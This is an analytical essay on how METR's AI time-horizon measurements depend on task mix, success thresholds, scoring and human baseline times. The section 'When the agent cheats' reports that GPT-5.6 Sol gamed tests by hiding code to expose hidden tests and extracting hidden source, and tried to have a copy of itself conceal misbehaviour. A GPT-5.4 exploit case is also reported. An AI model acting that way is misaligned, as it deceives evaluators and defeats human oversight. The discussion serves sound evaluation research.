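No agreed mix of tasks represents the economy, or even one profession. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, whose main skills hardly appear in any of the benchmarks it studied. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. An average over that range would depend mostly on the weight given to each kind of work, and a list of separate horizons would be more useful to anyone who knows what work they want done.

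### Clean and messy tasks

Tasks in the same field also differ in how much they resemble ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues called some of their tasks "messy" and named several ways in which real work tends to be harder than their suite. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes five of them: the suite's tasks are scored automatically, involve no colleagues or rivals, rarely require the agent to conserve a limited resource, rarely penalize a single mistake heavily, and usually have surroundings that stay the same unless the agent changes them.

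The researchers divided these differences into 16 factors and gave a messiness score to every task that takes a person at least a minute. They compared models' success on the messier and cleaner halves. According to Witkin, no model passed more than 30% of the messier half. He argues that this should have been the headline result, since Kwa and colleagues themselves regard messier tasks as closer to real work.

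A weakness of his proposal is that an average pass rate depends on how long the tasks are, so a messy set with longer tasks would score low even if messiness had no effect. A fair comparison needs messy and clean tasks that take humans equally long. The 30% is also a figure for the models of early 2025. It shows that the headline horizon overstated those models' likely success on messy work, but it can't be applied to a model with a horizon of 12 hours.

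METR accepts the broader point, and its January note describes a further bias. Benchmark developers mostly make tasks that models may be able to do within a year or two, so kinds of work on which models are stuck may never enter the suite. Lee points out that in a workplace it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well. Such tasks do not fit naturally on the horizon scale because they have no single endpoint to time.

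### Tasks that call for judgement

In its November 2026 update, METR tested models on some non-software work alongside the longer software tasks of TH2. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, describes two exercises relevant to automating AI research. In the first, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the second, models scored philosophical arguments, and did so less well than people.

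The second exercise resembles one that METR (2026) used two months earlier in its pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5. That test included Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of conceptual arguments that already have ratings. Researchers can compare a model with existing ratings even when no program can check the answer.

Neither exercise yields a time horizon. A set of designs that all fail cannot yield one, because it does not show the task length at which success would cross 50%. The zero is also hard to interpret on its own, since METR's staff would presumably reject many proposals written by people too. Still, the result is a strong reason not to apply the week-long software figure to deciding which evaluations to build.

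The likely cause is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check each attempt, as it can in coding and maths. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes months to confirm. In its January note, METR concludes that any task a computer can score can also be used for training, so a benchmark that doesn't overstate real ability would have to be more realistic than the tasks AI companies train on. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on them.

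Another way to measure open-ended research is to compare costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates, METR put the human work behind each 1% speedup at about 16 hours, costing roughly $2,500. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed.

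Six models then worked from an already highly optimised record, with up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human labour, but expenditure and time horizons are not interchangeable, and METR considers the human cost very uncertain. Unlike a pass-or-fail score, though, the expenditure horizon can capture partial progress on a problem with no fixed end.

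### What researchers ask agents to do

The most direct evidence about real work comes from inside the AI companies. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

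*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, an update of 18 November 2026, estimates how often agents complete tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Success rates at OpenAI varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs but in 35% when launching them. They answered 72% of technical questions successfully but succeeded in 29% of cases when building environments for training and testing models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). When writing code for the systems that run finished models, they succeeded in 25% of cases. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success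 rates for broader groups of work from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. So agents at OpenAI succeeded less often at some programming than at work that involves no programming, although these rates do not separate short jobs from long ones.

In November, Naam used these data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that the benchmark charts badly mislead people about what AI can do. He puts the horizon at 80% success on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google, which published similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and at 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He compares these with horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models on which a gain of about five points has corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80%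 horizon. The predicted horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's.

OpenAI's published rates broadly support his reading. Placing each October rate at the middle of its time range on a logarithmic scale and drawing METR's curve through both gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives 51 minutes and 13 minutes. The 50% horizon grew two and a half times in seven months while the 80% horizon barely changed, which fits Naam's claim that the gap at 80% is widening. However, both 80% horizons are much shorter than the two-hour tasks they are based on, so they depend heavily on the curve.

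Part of the gap comes from the difference between the two scales. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a specialist, that alone could shrink the gap from 33 times to about three. Naam's benchmark figure, which works out at nearly nine hours for OpenAI, is also predicted from another index, not measured by METR. He reads an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview off METR's chart. OpenAI's 16 minutes is 15 times shorter than that, though the two figures are for different companies' models.

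Researchers also choose what to delegate. They may hand over harder jobs as agents improve, which would hold the success rate down, or learn which jobs to keep for themselves, which would raise it. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in task selection may explain part of the rise. A fixed task suite avoids this problem because every model is tested on the same tasks.

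METR had already expected a gap in the direction Naam found. In its 2025 study, it expected every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field, but it did not know how large the gap was or whether it would grow. Naam's comparison is a first attempt to answer both questions, but his figure of 33 times is weak because the two sides of the comparison count human hours differently.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated from internal Anthropic data that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats this as confirmation that AI is already speeding up its own development, and sees no clear bottleneck ahead. The estimate is compatible with Naam's short horizons because it concerns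 the speed of improvement, while he mainly describes the level reached. METR cautioned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check and may therefore exaggerate the real gains.

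## How often must the agent succeed, and what counts as success?

Besides the kind of task, METR's horizons and the success rates that OpenAI and Google report for real work depend on what share of attempts must succeed and on whether a person or a program judges each attempt. For its headline figure, METR uses a 50% success threshold and has a scoring program judge most attempts. Other reasonable choices can change the figure by a factor of ten or more.

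### The horizon at any success rate

On METR's success curve, an agent completes a task of length t with probability p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is its 50% horizon and β is the slope. To find the horizon at another success rate, fix p and solve for t. Rearranging gives 1/p − 1 = (t/h)^β. Raising both sides to the power 1/β and multiplying by h gives

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR states the same formula in its March 2026 note. At p = 50% the bracket equals 1, so the slope has no effect. At p = 80% the bracket is 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β). For an invented agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the formula gives these lengths:

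| Success rate | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 hours | about 10 hours |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 80% | 15 minutes | about 6 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes | about 1.5 minutes |
| 98% | about 73 seconds | about 5 seconds |
| 99% | about 36 seconds | under 2 seconds |

The time horizon depends more on the slope as the required success rate moves further from 50%. The two columns differ by a factor of 2.5 at 80% and by a factor of about 20 at 99%.

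If METR publishes both horizons for a model, the formula also gives β, which is ln 4 divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio. Claude Opus 4.5 had horizons of 289 and 27 minutes on TH1, a ratio of 10.7, so its β is about 0.59. GPT-5 had horizons of 137 and 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5, so its β is about 0.81.

The average slope of about 0.6 in METR's comparison of different kinds of work is measured per doubling of task length, so it can't be used directly as β in the formula. Doing so would give an 80% horizon of a tenth of the 50% figure, when the right answer is a fifth.

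### The 80% horizons of recent models

The table shows the two horizons and the slope that each pair implies. The two rows for Claude Opus 4.6 give the figures before and after METR corrected its curve fit in March 2026.

| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | TH1.1 | 3.5 min | 37 s | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | TH1 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.81 |
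| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | TH1 | 2 h 42 min | 32 min | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first published | TH1.1 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | TH1.1 | about 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | 0.60 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | TH1.1 | roughly 16 h | about 4 h | 1.0 |

Two of the 80% figures are less direct than the others. The corrected figure for Opus 4.6 is calculated from a table in METR's March note, which gives an adjusted value of 1 hour 16 minutes and lists it as 9% above the unadjusted one. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads the Mythos Preview figure off METR's chart as about four hours. The slope for Mythos Preview is also uncertain, because METR considers 50% horizons above 16 hours unreliable. If the model's true 50% horizon were 32 hours, β would be about 0.67.

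The ranking of models can depend on the success rate required. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 78% longer than that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released five days earlier, but its 80% horizon was five minutes shorter. METR attributed this to Opus 4.5's flatter success curve, since the model did better mainly on the longer tasks. The fitted curves give Codex-Max an 81% chance of completing a half-hour task and Opus 4.5 a 79% chance. For an eight-hour task, the chances are 28% and 43%.

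The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so it can't independently confirm it. If an agent starts passing more very long tasks, the whole curve flattens, which can shorten its 80% horizon even if its results on short tasks stay the same. A co-author of the original paper acknowledges this in METR's note on the measure's limits, and calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". He would prefer a more flexible curve, but the suite has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters. Other reasonable curves can double a recent model's 80% horizon.

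The choice of tasks also affects the 80% figure. When METR left out the public tasks, most recent models' 80% horizons fell, and they generally moved more than the 50% horizons. For Opus 4.6, METR's adjusted figures imply a fall from about 70 minutes to about 51, which is proportionally smaller than the 40% drop in its 50% horizon. Its success curve therefore looks slightly steeper on the private tasks.

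An independent reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by a factor of about ten because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of passing a typical one-hour task, but half of one-hour tasks are much easier and half are much harder. If its chance is 99% on the easier ones and 17% on the harder ones, its average success rate is only 58%. The easier tasks add little because the agent's chance can't rise much above 80%. At 50%, the chance can rise as far as it can fall, so the variation largely cancels out and has little effect on the 50% horizon.

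The factor of ten is probably too large if METR's curve is read as an average over all its tasks. METR fits the curve to easy and hard tasks together, which already makes the fitted slope shallower and the 80% horizon shorter. The criticism fully applies to anyone who reads the 80% horizon as the agent's reliability on a typical task. In its March note, METR lists giving each task its own difficulty among the changes it had not yet been able to try.

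### Why there is no 99% horizon

The formula gives a 99% horizon for any model, but the result means little. The horizon is about 20 seconds for Opus 4.6, with a β of 0.6, and about ten minutes for Mythos Preview, with a β of 1. Almost all of that thirty-fold rise comes from the change in slope. If β had stayed at 0.6, the horizon for Mythos Preview would be under half a minute.

To measure a 99% horizon directly, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 different tasks in a row (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so even a perfect score on 300 tasks would only just support a claim of 99%. Running a smaller set of tasks many times would not help, because the set might not include the kind of task the agent fails. If each band covered a tenfold range of lengths, the scale from one second to 30 hours would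 need about five bands and 1,500 tasks, while TH1.1 has 228.

The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors. If 2% of them had broken instructions or a scoring program that rejected correct work, no agent could score above 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model. The tasks would need to be very short as well, and METR says short tasks are harder to design and human times on them are harder to measure reliably.

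METR expects the true horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. Marcus replies that nobody has data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether the curves would keep rising there. METR's argument can establish little, because if β stays the same from one model to the next, the formula makes horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor, whatever happens on real tasks where an agent almost never fails. The similar trends at 50% and 80% therefore show that the slope has not drifted much over the years, but they include no observations of rare failures. The slopes in the table also range from 0.53 to 1.0 among recent models.

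### What a 50% success rate conceals

Among tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 always passed about a third and always failed another third, which matters to anyone who can retry a failed task.

Suppose an agent always passes a third of the tasks, always fails another third, and has an even chance on each attempt at the rest. It succeeds on 50% of tasks at the first attempt and 65% within four, and it can never exceed 67%. With an even chance on every task, it would succeed on 94% within four attempts. Retrying therefore helps much less than one would expect from the 50% rate. However, a user who learns which kinds of task the agent reliably passes can delegate those with more confidence than a 50% rate would justify.

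"Always failed" here means that the agent failed all of METR's runs, usually six. An agent with a 5% chance of success on a task would fail all six runs about 74% of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in a hundred runs. METR's runs therefore cannot distinguish a very small chance of success from none, and the difference matters to someone who can make hundreds of attempts.

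### Which success rate suits which question

Marcus argues that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI, so a graph that requires only 50% success, a level he calls arbitrary, doesn't measure the property that matters most. Witkin points out that METR's 80% chart shows similar growth but much shorter tasks, and warns that even those figures are easy to overinterpret because many of the tasks are unrealistic. They are right for a company deciding what work to give an agent without checking it, and even 80% is too low. An agent that must complete ten stages in a row, with an 80% chance of success at each and no way to fix mistakes, finishes 11% of the time. With a 98% chance at each stage, it finishes 82% of the time.

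The 50% threshold has statistical advantages. At that point the curve's slope does not affect the horizon, a few faulty tasks distort it least, and results are most informative about it. The threshold also suits work that is quick to check. A researcher who can tell at a glance whether a program runs may gain from an agent that fails half the time, because discarding a bad attempt wastes little time. How much the researcher gains depends on the time spent writing instructions, waiting and checking, which the horizon does not measure. METR says that estimating research speedup from horizons would require records of that time, such as screen recordings.

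Some dangerous uses call for a lower success rate than 50%. An attacker who can make many attempts, and can see when one works, needs only one success, so a 20% horizon would fit that case better. On METR's curve, the ratio of the 20% horizon to the 50% horizon equals the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. For GPT-5, the 20% horizon is about 12.5 hours, against a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. For Opus 4.6 it is about 120 hours, which is four times the longest task in TH1.1 and too long for the suite to measure. But a failed intrusion can alert the defenders, and an attacker with only one chance needs a reliable agent as much as a company does.

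The choice of success rate also depends on which mistake would be worse. In 2025, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk, incremental improvement when it assessed the risks of automated AI research and of "rogue replication", in which an AI system copies itself and operates beyond human control. METR cited a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. For ruling out a danger, a 50% horizon is more cautious than an 80% one because it is longer, and an agent that fails half of all three-hour tasks will fail even more of the multi-day ones. The 50% horizon is less suitable for showing that an agent is dependable, because it overstates the length of task the agent can complete reliably.

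*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with the reliability of METR's own human baseliners instead of using a fixed success rate. People fail long tasks more often than short ones, so the standard becomes easier as tasks get longer. If people completed 40% of the eight-hour tasks, a model that also completed 40% would match them at that length, even though its 50% horizon would be shorter than eight hours. Horizons measured this way have grown much more steeply than METR's.

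This comparison is useful because many readers want to know whether the agent is as good as a person, but it depends on human failures reflecting the difficulty of the task. METR says that its baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so it leaves failed attempts out of its human times. Counting those failures as evidence of difficulty would make people look less reliable than they are, and models would appear to match them too early. The comparison would be more convincing with baselines designed to measure how often people fail.

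### When the agent cheats

Choosing a success rate assumes agreement on which attempts succeeded. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported a case in which the choice of what counted as success changed a horizon by a factor of more than 20. While testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the TH1.1 suite before release, METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

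METR defines cheating on its suite as improving the score by exploiting faults in the test environment, or by using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In some runs GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways:

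| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that under the standard rule the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview. Counting the same runs as successes gives it a horizon of nearly seven working weeks. The upper end of the interval in the middle row, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

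Leaving out the disputed runs removes the evidence that matters most. METR says that doing so left no data for several informative long tasks. A horizon depends heavily on the long tasks where an agent starts to fail, and on TH1.1 a difference of only five or six passes among the 31 longest tasks separates a 12-hour horizon from a 40-hour one. The missing runs are also unlikely to be a random sample. If the model cheated mostly on tasks it could not solve honestly, leaving those runs out removes failures and makes the horizon too long.

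The standard rule can make the horizon too short when a model takes a shortcut on a task it could have completed properly, and too long when reviewers miss cheating and count it as a pass. The 11.3 hours is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the model achieved within the rules, but only a rough guide to what it could achieve if it tried to solve every task honestly. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

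The horizon therefore depends heavily on the people who review suspicious runs. They have to decide whether an unusual method was a clever solution or broke the rules, which depends on what the instructions forbade. METR also believes that the wording of the tasks and of the scaffold's prompts affects how often a model cheats. Two laboratories could get different horizons for the same model on the same tasks because one told the agent more clearly what it must not do.

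METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR took some reassurance from OpenAI noticing and sharing these incidents, but said it might worry more if a later model showed far fewer of them, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Under the standard rule, a model that cheated as often but hid it better would get a longer time horizon without being any better at the work.

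GPT-5.4 had a milder version of the same problem a few months earlier. Smith, in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, puts its horizon at 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if exploits count as successes. The article is an AI-generated summary, so its figures deserve some caution, but a ratio of 2.3 is plausible given the much larger one for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both ratios are right, the scoring rule now affects some models' horizons more than the choice between TH1 and TH1.1, which changed no horizon in METR's comparison by more than 57%.

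### Automatic tests and human judgement

A solution can pass a scoring program without cheating and still be unusable. Tests check only what their author thought to test, but a programmer who receives the work also cares whether it is readable, fits the rest of the project and will be easy to change. In a passage of its paper that Witkin quotes, METR concedes that automatic scoring limits the form a solution can take and tends to make tasks less open-ended and less dependent on sensible value judgements.

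In follow-up work, METR compared the two kinds of scoring and found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the result as a whole than when an algorithm scored it.

A second comparison used SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problem reports in open-source software projects. An agent gets the report and the project's code, and automated tests check whether its change fixes the problem. According to the news digest *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the projects' maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed the tests, citing poor code quality and violations of project conventions.

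A rejection rate of that size could do great damage to a 50% horizon. Suppose maintainers accept a fixed share q of the solutions that pass the tests, whatever the length of the task. The chance of a usable solution is then q times the chance of a pass, and it falls to 50% at a length of

h(2q − 1)^(1/β)

For an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the horizon for usable work would be as follows. The shares are invented.

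| Share of passing solutions that people accept | 50% horizon for usable work |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12 hours |
| 90% | about 8.3 hours |
| 75% | about 3.8 hours |
| 60% | about 49 minutes |
| 50% | none |

At 50% acceptance the agent has no 50% horizon, because people would reject half of its work even on tasks so short that it always passes. The horizon falls steeply as acceptance drops because the success rate changes slowly with task length, so tasks must be much shorter to make up for a modest cut in that rate.

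The SWE-bench result can't be used directly as q in this formula, because the benchmark's tasks differ from those in METR's suite and the share accepted probably varies with task length. Maintainers also reject changes written by people, so the agents' rejection rate should be compared with the rate at which the same reviewers would reject human solutions. A rejected change may still be useful if a programmer can fix it in a few minutes. The two METR comparisons show that test pass rates overstate how often agents produce finished work, but they do not provide a single correction factor for the horizon.

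Human scoring is slow. With six runs on each of TH1.1's 228 tasks, a reviewer who spent half an hour on each run would need about 680 hours to score a single model. Reviewers also disagree with one another, while a scoring program applies the same test to every model. The AI classifier that OpenAI used on its internal data can score many more runs than human reviewers can, but the results then reflect the classifier's mistakes as well as the agents'.

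The better kind of scoring depends on who will use the work. For a project that will maintain the code for years, a reviewer's verdict is the better score. An attacker who wants a program to break into a computer system needs it to work only once, even if the code is untidy. Research code falls in between, because a scientist may throw away the script for one experiment but has to rely on the infrastructure that runs all of them. Automatic scoring therefore overstates an agent's usefulness more for an employer than for an attacker.

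## How reliable are the human times that define the scale?

A mistake in the human times changes the scale for every model, whereas misjudging a run changes only one pass or failure. The success curve depends only on the ratio of a task's human time to the agent's horizon. If people needed only half the time METR recorded for every task, every horizon would halve, and the error could not be detected from the models' results.

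### Who the baseliners are and what they earn

According to METR, most of its baseliners attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and those who attempt software tasks have more experience than those who attempt machine-learning or cybersecurity tasks. If less experienced people take longer, a machine-learning task will count as longer than an equally hard software task, and this will overstate the time horizon of a model that is good at machine learning.

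Witkin objects that HCAST, the largest source of METR's tasks, recruited its baseliners mainly through the professional network of METR's employees. The 140 baseliners made 563 attempts, about four each. METR used 286 successful attempts for the 97 HCAST tasks in TH1, roughly three per task, and Witkin expects that the easy tasks had more and the hard ones fewer. He calls it unscientific to generalise to all software engineers from about three people per task who belong to the same social network.

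The shared background of the people timed is a bigger problem than their small number. One person's slow time on one task partly cancels another's fast time on the next. But if METR's contacts are unusually quick, all the human times are too short, and hiring more people from the same network would not help. The published horizons would then be too short as well, which would not support the claim that the graph exaggerates what AI can do.

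Witkin also criticises the pay, which might have the opposite effect. Baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Anyone who completed a task received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all the baseliners spent on it. The fastest person received a further bonus of their full hourly rate multiplied by the same average. Witkin thinks it is bizarre to measure how long people take while paying them more for taking longer.

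Suppose the rate is $80 an hour and the average time is four hours. The fastest baseliner, who finishes in three hours, earns $240 in wages and $480 in bonuses, or $240 an hour. Someone who finishes in five hours earns $400 in wages and a $160 bonus, or $112 an hour. The bonuses therefore give a strong incentive to work quickly only to people with a realistic chance of coming first. Anyone else earns another $80 by working an hour longer. How much this slowed people down depends on whether they had other well-paid work waiting and whether they could guess how fast the others were.

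METR accepts that its baseliners' lack of background also makes the times longer than someone who knew the project would need. In its note on the measure's limits, METR adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners. It estimates that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, and says that consistency mattered most. Consistency makes comparisons between models fairer, but it does not help a reader work out what kind of person would take 12 hours on a task at a 12-hour horizon.

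### Turning several attempts into one time

If three baseliners complete a task in 2, 3 and 12 hours, the geometric mean of their times is about 4.2 hours (the cube root of 2 × 3 × 12) and the arithmetic mean is about 5.7 hours. METR estimates that using the arithmetic mean throughout would raise its averages by about 25%.

The geometric mean suits the curve fit, which uses the logarithm of time. A person who takes three times the typical time cancels out one who takes a third of it, so one very slow attempt does not dominate the result. The arithmetic mean would suit an employer better, because an employer who gives the job to many people pays for all the hours they work, including the slow workers' extra hours.

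Suppose a fourth baseliner gives up after eight hours. METR leaves this attempt out, so the estimate for the task stays at 4.2 hours. But that person needed more than eight hours, and even if they would have finished a moment later, the geometric mean of the four times would be 4.9 hours.

Survival analysis uses this information better. Medical researchers developed such methods for trials that end while some patients are still alive, when they know only that those patients outlived the trial. If people's times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the spread METR has measured between its baseliners, the most likely typical time for the task is about 5.6 hours, a third longer than METR's method gives. If three people instead of one had given up after eight hours, the estimate would be about 7.8 hours.

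METR agrees that this method would increase its estimates of task length. But it also says that many baseliners failed for reasons unrelated to the task, and such a failure doesn't show that the task takes longer than the time the person spent on it. The right correction therefore lies between leaving out every failure and counting them all, and depends on why people stopped.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* argues that leaving out failures shortens the measured times of the hardest tasks most. Baseliners could drop a task if they were getting nowhere, and METR mostly stopped them at eight hours. The contributor compares a task that takes people 1 to 10 hours with one that takes 1 to 100 hours, with every time in each range equally likely. Both would get about the same measured time, because METR would count only the people who finished within eight hours.

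The geometric mean of the successful times would be about 4 hours for both tasks, but the true figures are 4.8 hours for one and 38 hours for the other. Only about 7% of people would finish the harder task in time, so three baseliners would all fail about 80% of the time, and METR would then use an estimate instead of a measured time. In the remaining cases, a task that typically takes a working week would be recorded in the suite as taking half a day.

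### Tasks without a measured time

If nobody attempted a task or nobody succeeded, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes after consulting an expert. METR has measured times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1, so the estimates are concentrated among long tasks, where they affect the leading models' time horizons most.

The HCAST contributor distrusts these estimates, largely because of what happened with their own task. No baseliner completed it, so METR's main evidence for its length was the number of hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor trusts the tester but points out that this arrangement rewarded exaggeration. METR's data also list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10, which can't both be right.

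When the contributor repeated the analysis without the tasks whose human times were estimated, the long-run trend hardly changed. One possible reason is that most of these tasks were so hard that no model of early 2025 ever passed them. If a model with a one-hour horizon fails a task, listing that task at 18 hours instead of 10 makes little difference to the model's fitted curve. The contributor warned that this might not hold for later models, and it no longer does. A model with a horizon of about 12 hours passes many of the longest tasks, so the lengths METR assigned to them now affect its estimated horizon.

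A co-author of the METR paper replied to the post that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on baselining. The co-author wished that every task had a baseline, but expected METR to adopt a different kind of safety argument before that happened. Of the paper's claims, another METR researcher was most confident that an exponential trend exists, less confident in the exact doubling time, still less in the horizons themselves, and least confident about how far any of this applies to real software work.

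METR seems to have used a mix of measured and estimated times for TH2 as well, since the November update by Kinniment and colleagues has an appendix called "Difficulty Estimation and Baselining". Measuring human times on very long tasks would be expensive. At the pay rates Witkin reports, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 to $16,000 before bonuses, so three attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost $720,000 to $1.44 million. Anyone relying on the work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra should therefore check how many of the tasks around 40 hours long a person has finished.

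### How large the random errors are

In its March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR measured how much the human times vary. For the baselines, it compared the times of different people who had completed the same task. For the estimates, it took those a researcher had made before any baseliner succeeded at the task and compared them with the measured times.

In this analysis, a task's true length means the typical time that many baseliners would need. About 80% of single baselines fall within a factor of three of that length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. So if a researcher estimates that a task takes 16 hours, there is about an 80% chance that its true length is between 4 and 64 hours. Averaging several baselines reduces the error. If the 16 hours came from three successful attempts, the 80% range would be about 9 to 28 hours.

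The figure for estimates may be too optimistic, because METR could check estimates only for tasks that somebody eventually completed. It uses estimates for tasks that nobody completed, and people may find those harder to judge. In an online discussion of the METR data, Barry recalled hearing that only 60% of the estimates for some tasks fell within a factor of three of the average measured time, whereas METR's model of the errors implies about 70%. This is weak evidence, because Barry was passing on a half-remembered remark, but it also suggests that the figure is too optimistic.

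### Why random errors lengthen the longest horizons

Overestimates and underestimates of human times cancel out for a model whose horizon is near the middle of the suite, but not for one near the top. Medium-length tasks far outnumber very long ones, so a task METR lists at 30 hours is more likely to be a shorter task with an overestimated time than a longer one with an underestimated time. A model that passes it gets credit for a 30-hour task, though the work may take a human only 15 hours.

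An invented suite shows the size of the effect. Suppose the true task lengths form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on m = 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of s = 2.5 in natural logarithms. About two thirds of the tasks then take between 50 seconds and two hours. The recorded lengths contain random errors with a standard deviation of e = 0.8, close to METR's figure for a single baseline. A model with a true 50% horizon of h then appears to have a horizon of

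m(h/m)^(1 + e²/s²)

With these numbers, the exponent is about 1.10, and the horizons come out as follows.

| True 50% horizon | Horizon measured with noisy times |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 8 hours | about 12 hours |
| 40 hours | about 70 hours |

The real suite is less tidy, and adding long tasks moves its centre upwards, which reduces the error. But METR found the same pattern in its own data, where errors in the task lengths made little difference to 50% horizons until Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to come close to the end of the scale. This also explains why adding random noise to the baselines had a minimal effect on the original paper's results, as METR reported in its earlier note.

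### Estimating a horizon without the errors

METR can't remove the errors from its task lengths, so its March note uses a method called SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate") to estimate what the horizon would be without them. METR added noise to the TH1.1 data by multiplying each task length by a random factor, with larger factors for estimated times than for measured ones. It left the SWAA tasks unchanged because it had timed them differently and they hardly affect the leading models' horizons. It made 200 altered datasets at each of several noise levels, fitted the success curve to each, and recorded how the horizon changed as the noise increased. It then extended this trend back past the noise level of the real data to zero noise.

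For Claude Opus 4.6, the corrected horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% shorter than the published 11 hours 59 minutes. METR concludes more generally that the correction could cut this model's horizon by 25% to 40%. Without the public tasks, the corrected horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published figure. For most of the other curve shapes METR tried, the correction brought the full-suite results closer together, at around seven or eight hours.

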